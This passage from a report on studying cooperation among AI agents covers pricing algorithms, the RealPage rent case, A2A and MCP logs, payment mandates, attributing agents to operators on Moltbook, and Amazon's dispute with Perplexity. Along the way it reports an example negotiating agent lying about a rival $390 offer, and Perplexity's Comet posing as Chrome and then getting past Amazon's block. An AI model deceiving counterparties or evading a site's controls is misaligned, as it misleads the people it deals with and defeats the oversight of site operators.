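Another explanation is that each program does what is best for its owner, without any coordination. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) draws on MacKay's research with the economist Zach Brown to argue that ordinary pricing algorithms can raise prices above the competitive level without collusion. For example, suppose a shop sells a refurbished laptop for $460, and a rival's program checks that price every few minutes and always charges $1 less. If the shop cuts its price to $430,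 the rival will charge $429 within minutes. The shop would gain few customers and earn $30 less on every laptop it was going to sell anyway, so it leaves the price at $460. Both shops then charge more than they would if the rival's program ignored the shop's price.

This complicates using prices to measure cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the researcher can see that two players gave up a gain. The shop in the example gives up nothing by keeping its price, because a price cut would have cost it money. An observer who has only the two prices could record the sellers as cooperating when one of them had no better move.

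The remaining explanation is shared software, and it has become more relevant as firms build on the same few language models. WatersTechnology's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading* reports that Alejandro Lopez Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found "very strange, correlated trading behavior" in trading strategies written by language models. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* (2026) reports that the FCA warned in July 2026 that reliance on a small group of models and providers could create common points of failure. Two agents running on the same model may buy the same share at the same time because they reason alike, without either noticing the other.

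No field study of retail prices from 2025 or 2026 appears to distinguish between these explanations for language-model agents. The table lists the evidence such a study would need.

| Explanation | Pattern in the prices | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared costs | Prices rise together, but margins stay about the same | Wholesale prices or invoices |
| Each program responds to the other in its owner's interest | Fast responses and high margins | The programs' rules, and tests of how they react to a price cut |
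| Shared software or data | Prices move together among one vendor's customers | The vendor's customer list and the data its software uses |
| Coordination | High margins, with price cuts that draw retaliation until prices recover | Instructions, messages between the firms, and reruns of the programs |

Even retaliation is ambiguous in a price series, because answering a rival's price cut with a deeper one may serve to punish the rival or to win its customers. Rerunning the pricing program against a rival that never recovers might reveal the difference, since a program that only competes for customers has no reason to return to a high price once its rival has given in. But researchers would need the program itself, which firms rarely hand over unless a court makes them.

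### The RealPage case

Lawsuits can make such internal evidence public. In the best-known pricing example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data to help competing landlords raise rents. The case was among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025).

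Prosecutors claimed that RealPage combined private data from rival landlords, that its software had features to limit rent cuts, and that the company hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Nobody could have found these details in a list of rents. If true, they would identify the mechanism behind the rents, whereas an economist with only the rents would have had to choose between several explanations, including a housing shortage.

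RealPage's software could also accept its own recommendations automatically. This affects how the case is classified, because a person made the final decision when a landlord's staff reviewed each rent, but one vendor's software was in effect setting prices for both landlords when two competitors used automatic acceptance. Records of which landlords had turned the feature on would be useful to researchers, and RealPage presumably has them.

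RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. According to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*, it agreed to stop using rivals' private data for current recommendations and to train its models only on data at least a year old. Automatic acceptance would be off unless a customer turned it on. ProPublica reported that the company would also end the market surveys it had used to gather private information, and that a judge still had to approve the terms.

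The U.S. Department of Justice also required RealPage to accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the remaining case against landlords. The court had entered a final consent judgment as to one of those landlords, LivCor, by July 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The settlement with RealPage did not end separate lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action by tenants in Tennessee.

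Because the RealPage case was settled, outsiders mainly have the complaint, for which prosecutors chose passages that helped their case. A trial would have made more of the internal documents public and let both sides dispute what they meant. No court decided whether the software had raised rents, or by how much. The monitor checks that RealPage complies with the settlement, but the announced terms don't give academics access to the company's data.

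Lawsuits also target firms that prosecutors suspect of harm, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often pricing programs coordinate. They are more useful for learning how coordination could happen, so that researchers can look for the same behavior in larger sets of prices.

The settlement creates one good opportunity for research. It changes the data that RealPage's software can use, while costs and housing supply should change no more for its customers than for other landlords nearby. If rents in buildings that use the software fall relative to similar buildings, that would be evidence that the private data had kept them high. If they don't fall, the data may have mattered little, or the landlords may have learned to follow each other's advertised rents instead. Anyone can collect advertised rents, but a researcher also needs to know which buildings use RealPage and when each one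 changed its settings.

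## Traffic over agent communication protocols

Data on rents, fuel prices and share prices doesn't include any messages between the parties, and agents built on language models write a lot of them. When two agents belong to different companies, a shared protocol sets the format of their messages and so affects what each company's log can contain. The main protocol for this is A2A, which Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol, but that figure doesn't measure how much traffic they send over it.

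### One exchange over A2A

Suppose Dana's shopping agent and the repair shop's agent had settled the laptop sale directly over A2A instead of through the marketplace. Dana's agent would first fetch the shop agent's card, a short file that its operator publishes at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's name, version and skills, the address where it receives messages, and the login methods it accepts.

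Dana's agent then sends a message that offers $340. Each message has an identifier and one or more parts, which can hold text, a file or structured data such as a price. The shop's agent can answer with a single message or open a task, A2A's unit of work. Here it opens a task, asks for $430 and sets the task's state to "input required". Dana's agent replies under the same task ID, the shop's agent lowers its price to $405, and Dana's agent accepts. The shop's agent attaches the order as an artifact, A2A's term for a result, and marks the task as completed.

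The table lists the fields that could matter most to a study of cooperation, based on the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

| Field | Possible use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Identifies the shop's agent and its version | No field for the model; the company's name is optional; Dana's agent doesn't need a card |
| Context ID | Links several tasks in one conversation | Agents may discard old contexts |
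| Messages | Contain offers, promises and threats | The shop's side chooses which ones to keep in the task's history |
| Task state | Separates completed, failed, cancelled and rejected tasks | No state for an offer or an agreement |
| Artifact | Contains the agreed terms | Doesn't show whether the goods arrived |

Task states are useful because they can record refusals, which leave nothing on a public ledger. But an agent may mark a task as rejected either because it won't do the work or because it can't, and only the first is a choice about cooperation. An agent could also mark a failed negotiation as completed because the conversation finished. A researcher would therefore have to read the messages to find the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

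Under the specification, a task's history may omit messages from before the task existed. Dana's agent offered $340 before the shop's agent opened the task, so the shop's record could begin at $430. A researcher with only that record couldn't tell how far the buyer had moved from its first offer, though the start-up that runs Dana's agent might have its own copy of that offer.

The message format also makes it hard to tell whether two agents were talking. A2A labels every message from the requesting side "user", whether a person or an agent wrote it. In an example from the A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP*, either a car owner or the owner's assistant agent tells a repair shop's agent about a rattling noise, and the shop's log could look the same in both cases.

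A2A is deliberately designed so that agents can exchange messages and results without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools, which the specification calls opaque execution. This makes it easier for companies to let their agents work together without giving away trade secrets. But even a complete A2A transcript of the laptop sale would include the false claim about a $390 laptop but not the search results that could disprove it.

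### Calls to tools over MCP

Those search results would be in the log of Dana's agent's MCP calls. MCP usually connects an agent to a tool or data source. In the car-repair example, a mechanic agent uses MCP to read the car's error codes and raise a lift. It uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock. The lift has no principal whose interests could conflict with the car owner's, so its responses can't be evidence of cooperation.

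MCP logs can still supply the options missing from A2A logs. A log of the laptop search would contain the query and the results, including the equally good machine for $420. A researcher who joined that log to the A2A transcript could see that Dana's agent accepted $405 when the alternative cost only $15 more.

Some tool calls may reach an agent. The A2A project's guide says that an agent could offer its simpler skills as MCP-style tools. If a supplier offered a tool called "get quote" and a negotiating agent chose each quote, the buyer's log would show an ordinary tool call. A study that collected only A2A traffic would miss this exchange, and researchers studying MCP traffic would have to ask the supplier what produced the quote.

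### Who can read the traffic

A2A requires encryption in production, so an internet provider between the two companies can see that their servers exchanged data but can't read it. The two companies can read the data, and so can the developers of any models they rent.

Operators often let other companies handle the traffic too. A gateway is a server that checks logins and limits requests before they reach an agent. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* highly recommends managing outside access this way. A content-delivery network does similar work on servers around the world. Both usually have to decrypt requests for this, so whoever runs them can read or count the requests. Monitoring services, which help find faults, receive traces from operators.

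Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* charts how often bots fetch web pages that haven't changed since their last visit. Cloudflare can measure this because the requests pass through its delivery network, which is one of the largest. It could probably also count A2A requests without reading any messages, since clients using version 1.0 of the protocol have to put the version number in a header on each request. No network operator appears to have published such a count, although it would be the best available measure of A2A traffic volume.

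Even a delivery network may carry only part of an exchange. A2A lets the shop's agent send updates to a separate address that Dana's operator supplies, so a network in front of the shop's server would carry Dana's offers but might not carry the shop's later updates.

### Counting agents from outside

Outsiders can count agent cards and servers. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a July 2026 check of 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, about 0.3% served an agent card, representing 65 providers. The share across the whole web is probably lower, because companies with APIs are more likely than most to publish a card.

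Lane also graded the cards and found that only 10 of the 65 followed the standard. This figure is unreliable because Lane counted the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although version 1.0 requires it. Lane's finding that some cards point to MCP servers is more useful. A company may publish a card only to describe its service, so even a valid card doesn't show that other agents send messages to the service.

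Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains in April 2026. Fewer than 15 passed any of its checks for machine-readable descriptions of what a site can do, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). The checks cover MCP server cards but apparently not A2A agent cards. A low figure is also not surprising because many popular sites have no service to offer an agent.

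MCP servers are much more common, but the counts vary with the method. By May 2026, the scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints, according to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026). Padilla contacted candidate addresses directly in four runs in July and confirmed only 640 servers, partly because each run checked at most 4,110 addresses. Servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 confirmed in the third run, 41.6% were gone three days later, so anyone who wanted their logs would have had to ask almost immediately.

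Directories list a similar number of servers to Censys. *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports 21,587 on PulseMCP, the largest directory, and 19,479 on mcpservers.org. Both block automated collection, so the study had to leave them out. Researchers can therefore have trouble collecting even public server descriptions, let alone logs.

Scans may also miss the servers that matter most for business negotiations. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) notes that its scan may omit servers behind delivery networks, firewalls or private networks. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes agents that can be found only within one company or consortium. A manufacturer's agent that negotiates with approved suppliers would fit that description.

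None of these counts measures interaction, because a server that nobody has contacted counts as much as one that handles a million requests a day. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which covers 177,000 MCP tools, gets closer by using monthly downloads to estimate use. But a company may download a tool once and call it thousands of times, or download it repeatedly for testing and never use it with a customer.

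### Signed payment mandates

Agents also use shopping and payment protocols alongside A2A and MCP. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent fill a basket and pay through a shop's checkout. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with several large retailers to cover the whole purchase, from finding a product to support after the sale. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* says the company's scan checks for both protocols and for x402, but doesn't count them in a site's score. Records from these protocols, like those from ordinary checkouts, contain little bargaining if the shop sets the price.

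The card networks have adapted their own systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to identify agents to shops. With Mastercard Agent Pay, an agent pays with a token that replaces the card number, within limits delegated by the cardholder. In their survey of agents' blockchain payments, Zhang and colleagues note that the card network authorises each of these card payments independently. An agent that made ten small purchases for one task would therefore leave ten entries, and a researcher would need the agent's own log to connect them.

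Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, could fill a larger gap. It uses signed digital documents, called mandates, to record what someone authorised. The signature lets others check who approved a mandate and that nobody has changed it since. In the original design, an intent mandate sets limits for an agent buying something while its principal is away. A cart mandate covers specific goods at a specific price, and a payment mandate shows the payment network that an agent was involved.

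Dana's intent mandate might authorise the purchase of a used laptop for up to $480 by the end of the month. A researcher who had the mandate could check whether the agent stayed within its budget and calculate Dana's share of the surplus from the price limits. Dana would sign the mandate before the agent started, so it would exist even if the negotiation failed, unlike a payment record.

But a mandate would contain only part of the agent's instructions. Dana never saw the start-up's orders to open low and keep the limit secret, so a document she signed wouldn't include them. The $480 limit also doesn't reflect the equivalent laptop on sale for $420.

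When agents bargain, the shop's agent would have little reason to accept $405 if it could read the $480 limit first. A negotiating agent's mandate would therefore have to hide the limit from the seller until the two sides had agreed on a price. Researchers could still use the limit afterwards if Dana or her operator agreed to share it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a design by Acharya that would put proof of the user's intent on a public ledger, so that others could compare a payment with the limits the user approved. An agent that paid $479 for a poor laptop would still pass this check, and Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the unsolved problems.

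### What the logs record

Each operator also has internal logs, and many use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry divides a run into spans, each covering one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. All the spans from one run share a trace ID, and most also identify the operation that started them. A researcher can use these links to trace a particular offer back to the search that led to it.

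OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents add standard names for details such as the agent, the tool, the model requested and the model that produced the response. Fields for instructions and messages are optional, and software that follows the conventions omits them by default because they can be long and private. An operator can therefore follow the standard and have a precise record of when its agent sent messages and what they cost, but not their text.

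*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, also concludes that a shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. For example, two operators might both record a negotiation's result as "success", but one might mean that the agents agreed on a price and the other that the software ran without an error. A researcher who calculated a deal rate from their combined logs could therefore count negotiations that ended without a deal.

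Logs may also omit which model an agent used. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents that requires the name and version of the software around the model but makes identifying the model optional. When operators do record the model, the format distinguishes the one they requested from the one that answered. This distinction is useful for research on cooperation because a service may send a request to a different model version from the one the operator named.

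Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, also propose signing a statement that ties the logs to the finished work. Like a digest on a public ledger, the signature would reveal later changes but couldn't show that the log was complete or true. It also couldn't stop anyone from deleting the log.

### Joining two agents' logs

Each operator has only its own agent's reasoning and tool calls, so a researcher needs both logs to see why two agents reached a deal. If the logs don't share an identifier, the researcher might try to match entries by time. If the shop's agent serves many sellers and starts λ conversations per second, and the two operators' clocks differ by up to *w* seconds, a conversation in the buyer's log could match about 2*w*λ conversations in the seller's. With one new conversation per second and clocks up to five seconds apart, there would be about ten candidates.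 Message text, such as an offer of $340 for a particular laptop, would probably identify the right one, but only if both operators had logged it.

A2A provides a better way to match the logs, because the shop's agent creates a task ID and returns it to Dana's agent, so both operators can store it. A single-message reply has no task ID, but it has a message ID and a context ID. None of these IDs automatically appears in the log of a model call, tool call or payment. The second part of Ghumare's guide notes that developers complain about this, because each layer produces its own log. It advises them to record task and context IDs from the start.

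The A2A project also recommends that agents pass trace IDs to each other in standard web headers. If both operators did so, a researcher could follow a request from Dana's agent through the shop's agent to the shop's stock database. But operators don't have to follow the recommendation, and a company may replace trace IDs from outside because it has no reason to trust them. A2A also leaves the identities of users and clients to the login system and keeps them out of its messages. An operator that saved every message but not the login details might be unable to tell a researcher whose agent wrote each message.

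Both logs also have to exist at the same time. A2A's sample software stores tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases them unless the operator has connected a database. The specification sets no minimum period for keeping tasks. If the start-up deletes its logs after 30 days and the sales-software firm keeps its own for a year, a researcher has 30 days to get both.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

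The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of their systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
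| 19 | Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period |
| 26(6) | Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use a system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period |

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary shopping and supplier-negotiation agents, so most interactions that interest researchers fall outside these duties. A hiring system would be covered if it screened applicants and exchanged messages with their agents. But an applicant who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer, so the Act might preserve only the employer's half of the conversation.

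That half might also lack the messages. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but it lists specific contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. An employer could arguably comply with a log of only times, decisions and errors.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Authorities can demand a provider's logs under Article 21, but none of these articles gives researchers a right to see them.

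## Telling which agent, model and operator produced a record

Researchers who obtain a log still have to work out whether an agent or a person acted, which model the agent ran on, what instructions it had, who operated it, and whether two accounts share an operator. Evidence on one of these points is often no help with the others. For example, posts that appear exactly on the hour suggest that a program posted them, but don't show whose program it is or which model wrote the text.

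| Question | Possible mistake | Effect on a study of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or person? | A sales manager typed the shop's replies | The study credits a model with a person's concession |
| Which model? | The operator switched to a cheaper version halfway through | The study blends two models' behaviour |
| What instructions? | The principal asked for a friendly agent | Obedience looks like a generous disposition |
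| Who operated it? | The researcher takes the model's developer for the operator | The study blames the model for one start-up's sales tactics |
| Same operator? | One firm runs both the buyer and the seller | Transfers inside a firm look like cooperation between strangers |

Errors in recording which model an agent runs on tend to hide real differences between models. Suppose a log covers equal numbers of agents on two models, and each agent's label is right with probability *a*. The measured difference in cooperation is then 2*a* − 1 times the true difference. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates of GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 70 percentage points. If only 80% of the labels were right, the measured difference would be 42 points.

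Researchers who don't know that two agents have the same operator can mistake their agreement for cooperation between independent agents. If a share *c* of pairs have the same operator and always agree, and independent pairs agree with probability *p*, the measured agreement rate is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. With *c* at 20% and *p* at 40%, the measured rate is 52%. The error could be much larger in x402 payments, since Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of them stayed within one cluster of wallets.

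### Who stood behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook at first had little way to enforce its ban on posts by people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. It contained API keys, which work like passwords, for about 1.5 million agents linked to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The news outlet 404 Media found that outsiders could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login before reopening on 3 February 2026.

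So nobody can be sure that a post from before the reset came from the agent named on it, or even from that agent's owner. Holtz's data come entirely from before the reset, as do most of the days covered by *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* assumed the agents-only rule held and drew conclusions about how agents express selfhood. If people wrote many of the posts about consciousness, some of those conclusions are about people. There is no count of how many posts outsiders forged.

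The Wiz figures average 88 agents per person, but how often two agents share an operator depends on how evenly the agents are spread across people. The chance that two randomly chosen agents share an operator is the sum of the squares of each operator's fraction of the agents. That chance would be 1 in 17,000 if each of the 17,000 people ran 88 agents, but at least 1 in 9 if one person ran a third of all the agents. Most registered agents have never posted, so a study should calculate this chance for active agents only.

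Researchers could begin to group agents by operator, because Zerhoudi and colleagues collected owner data for every agent profile in MolbookTraces. Owners claim their agents through an account on the social network X, so agents with the same X account probably have the same operator. Agents with different X accounts may also share an operator, because a person can open several accounts.

### Posting rhythm

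Li tried to separate human-driven accounts from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. The OpenClaw software wakes agents on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions set at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean.

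The method needs several posts per account, so Li applied it only to the 9,838 accounts with at least five, about 18% of those in the data. Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%). The other 29.9% were ambiguous.

Irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is posting, even though regular timing is good evidence of automation. Lewis points out that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests and it tried again later, or because its owner's laptop was off. It may also run on schedule but choose not to post. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents on Moltbook and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes. One had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012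 seconds, which is too short for a person acting by hand.

Moltbook's shutdown could also make a regular agent look irregular. Suppose an agent posted every four hours for two weeks, apart from a 48-hour gap around the shutdown. With 71 gaps of 4 hours and one of 48, the mean is 4.6 hours and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the coefficient of variation is 1.1. The method would class this agent as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the long gap.

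Such errors could greatly change the main result. Let *h* be the true share of human-influenced accounts, *s* the share of those that the method flags, and *f* the share of autonomous accounts that it wrongly flags. The observed share is *o* = *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*), so *h* = (*o* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The observed share was 54.8%. If *s* is 90%, the true share is 56% when *f* is 10%, but only 12% when *f* is 50%. Li acknowledges having no accounts of known type for testing the method, so *s* and *f* are unknown.

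Li relies instead on what happened when Moltbook reopened, but gives two accounts. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the other, scheduled agents resumed before their owners got involved, because they needed no manual reconfiguration. Human-influenced and scheduled agents could have been prominent at different times, but the second account conflicts with Li's statement that the reset affected every agent's login. The dates are also uncertain. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

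Two other checks didn't support the method, as an account's timing was unrelated to both the promotional language in its posts and the characteristics of its owner's X account. Li interprets this as a sign that the three signals measure different kinds of human influence. The same result would be expected if timing measured something other than human influence, such as unreliable hosting.

Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the themes that made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans. Li looked for the first account to mention each of six themes. Li could classify four of those accounts by timing, and none was clearly autonomous. But if only 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

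The evidence on shared operators is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those Li had collected by then, almost all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but notes that their comments were more varied than usual. Comments from different accounts of the four were about as similar as comments from a single account. This fits one source quite well, since accounts with separate owners and prompts would normally each have a more distinct style. However, several owners who copied the same script could also produce this pattern.

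A further 174,282 comments, 39% of Li's collection, had no author name, so researchers can't assign them even to an account.

### What outside evidence can establish

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no method can determine from public data whether an agent chose to write a particular post. For any post an agent might write unprompted, its owner could have given a private instruction that would lead to the same text at the same time, and outsiders can't see those instructions.

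Researchers therefore can't be certain which explanation is right, but the two aren't equally likely. An owner could have ordered a post on an obscure point at 3:07 in the morning, but few would. To estimate how few, researchers need to know what instructions owners usually give, and a sample of volunteers' prompts could help.

Zerhoudi and colleagues count it as partial evidence of autonomy when an agent responds to an unexpected event sooner than a person could have written an instruction. A person probably didn't dictate a response that fast, but the owner may have told the agent in advance to comment on any breaking news. A slow response is no evidence either way.

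Several signals together are better evidence of automation than one alone. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where agents post paid tasks for people. It warns that a post made through the API may still come from a person, so it also looked for bursts of posts, reused templates and callback addresses, to which the site sends results automatically. The five busiest API accounts each showed at least two of these. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". The name "Claude" is weak evidence of which model was used, because an operator can enter any name.

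Some studies limit their claims instead of trying to classify accounts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether all its accounts were non-human, and restricts its findings to text that looks agent-written. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, also accept that people may have written some posts. How much this matters depends on the research question. A human-written request for help does little harm in a study of how agents respond to such requests, as long as agents wrote the responses, but counting it as an agent's post would be an error in a study of what agents talk about unprompted.

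### Signatures and credentials

Researchers wouldn't have to infer as much if agents carried proof of identity. Web Bot Auth provides such proof by signing web requests. The operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed web address. Before Dana's shopping agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, including the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Someone who copied the start-up's name but lacked its private key would fail this check.

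A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key sent the request. It doesn't show which model produced the message, or whether an employee typed it. The underlying standard also lets the sender choose which parts to sign, and the body of a message is protected only if the sender signs a digest of it. A log could therefore contain a valid signature next to an offer whose price somebody later altered.

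The card networks' credentials add approval from a third party. A shop that checks a signature under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol learns that the agent belongs to Visa's programme, and a Mastercard Agent Pay token shows that the cardholder allowed an agent to pay. Both could help researchers find agents' purchases in payment data, but often not failed negotiations.

Delegation tokens link an agent to its principal. Since 2020, OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, has had a standard for exchanging tokens that can name both a person and the party acting for them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending such systems with one token for the user, one for the agent, and one for what the user has allowed the agent to do. A shop could then check that Dana had authorised the start-up's agent to buy a laptop, but not whether she would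 have approved of the lie about a $390 offer.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. An instance is the right unit for studying behaviour, because millions of agents may run on one model, and one operator may give each customer's agent different instructions. Each identifier would link to information that the other party in an interaction could look up, such as the model and its safety record. The value of this information depends on who checks it, because an operator could enter the wrong model name.

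| Credential | What a valid one can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | The model, instructions and principal, and whether a person chose the action |
| Card-network credential | That a card network recognises the agent, or that a cardholder allowed it to pay | The model and instructions; often the failed negotiations |
| Delegation token | Which principal authorised the agent, and for what | The model, and whether the agent did what the principal wanted |
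| Instance identifier (Chan and colleagues) | Which instance acted, plus whatever the issuer has checked | Anything the issuer took on trust |

None of these credentials proves that two operators are independent. One owner can set up two companies and get a key for each, which only an ownership check would reveal. Delegation tokens could reveal shared principals, but some login systems deliberately give each site a different code for the same person. This prevents sites from tracking Dana, but also stops a researcher who combines their logs from noticing that she was behind two of the agents.

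A model's developer could prove which model an agent used by signing each response along with the model's version. An operator that runs its own model could use secure hardware that reports what software is running. Either method could also record a digest of the agent's instructions, but researchers would still need the instructions themselves to know what the agent was told to do.

The standards are at different stages. The IETF finished the general standard for signing web requests in 2024 and set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025. Cloudflare and others began using draft versions. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in a February 2026 concept paper how existing identity standards could apply to agents' identity and authorisation, but it did not set requirements. Even a finished standard would be voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large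 marketplace required it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried to impose such a requirement on Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop from a customer's Amazon account. Comet identified itself to Amazon's site as Google Chrome, so an ordinary visitor log would show a customer using Chrome. The dispute matters for research because it could determine whether shops' records distinguish agents from people, although Comet buys at listed prices and doesn't bargain with another agent.

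In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from its lawyer to Perplexity, Amazon argues that it can't monitor agents, or restrict those that put customers' data at risk, unless they identify themselves. It also complains that Perplexity's Comet may miss the best price or delivery option. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and let restaurants decide whether to take part.

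*Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a blog post in which Perplexity replied that a user's agent has "exactly the same permissions you have". On this view, a customer who may shop on Amazon may also have an assistant shop there for them.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds the technical defence that browsers often give misleading names because sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's identification includes the names of Mozilla and Safari, and the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often identify themselves as Chrome. Amazon also has a reason of its own to object to agents, since it sells prominent places in search results and agents can ignore them. If a site's terms could dictate which software visitors use, the site could also ban ad-blocking browsers.

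The history of browser names explains why Comet might have called itself Chrome at first, but it is a weaker defence of the alleged update, which came after Amazon had objected to the agent specifically. Amazon's security argument is also incomplete, because an agent that identifies itself is no harder to trick with prompt injection. Identification would, however, let Amazon watch or block agents known to be vulnerable.

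Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court barred Perplexity's Comet from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order during the appeal. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI joined. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

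On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law because the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers when Comet acts on the user's orders, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This appears to be the latest ruling in the case.

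The court did not decide that agents may conceal themselves. Retail Insight Network reports that the ruling is limited to the facts then before the court and sets no broader principles for AI agents. The case has gone back to the district court, and contract law may now matter more. Before the ruling was final, the privacy association IAPP's article *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argued that failing to identify an agent is at most a breach of Amazon's terms, not hacking.

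Amazon has since moved in that direction. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

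The court treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon, but a user who asks for a pack of batteries doesn't choose each click. Educated Guesswork notes that Comet's requests to Amazon come from the user's computer while its model runs on Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity can update the browser remotely. A researcher studying the agent's behaviour would therefore need Perplexity's records of the model and its instructions, whatever the courts decide about responsibility.

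Amazon evidently recognised both agents without their help, so its records may already separate some agents' visits from people's. But if Amazon blocks agents whose developers don't accept its terms, its logs will over-represent compliant agents and those that imitate people well enough to avoid detection. A researcher who treated these logs as a sample of all shopping agents would probably misjudge how agents behave.

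### The case against identifying every agent

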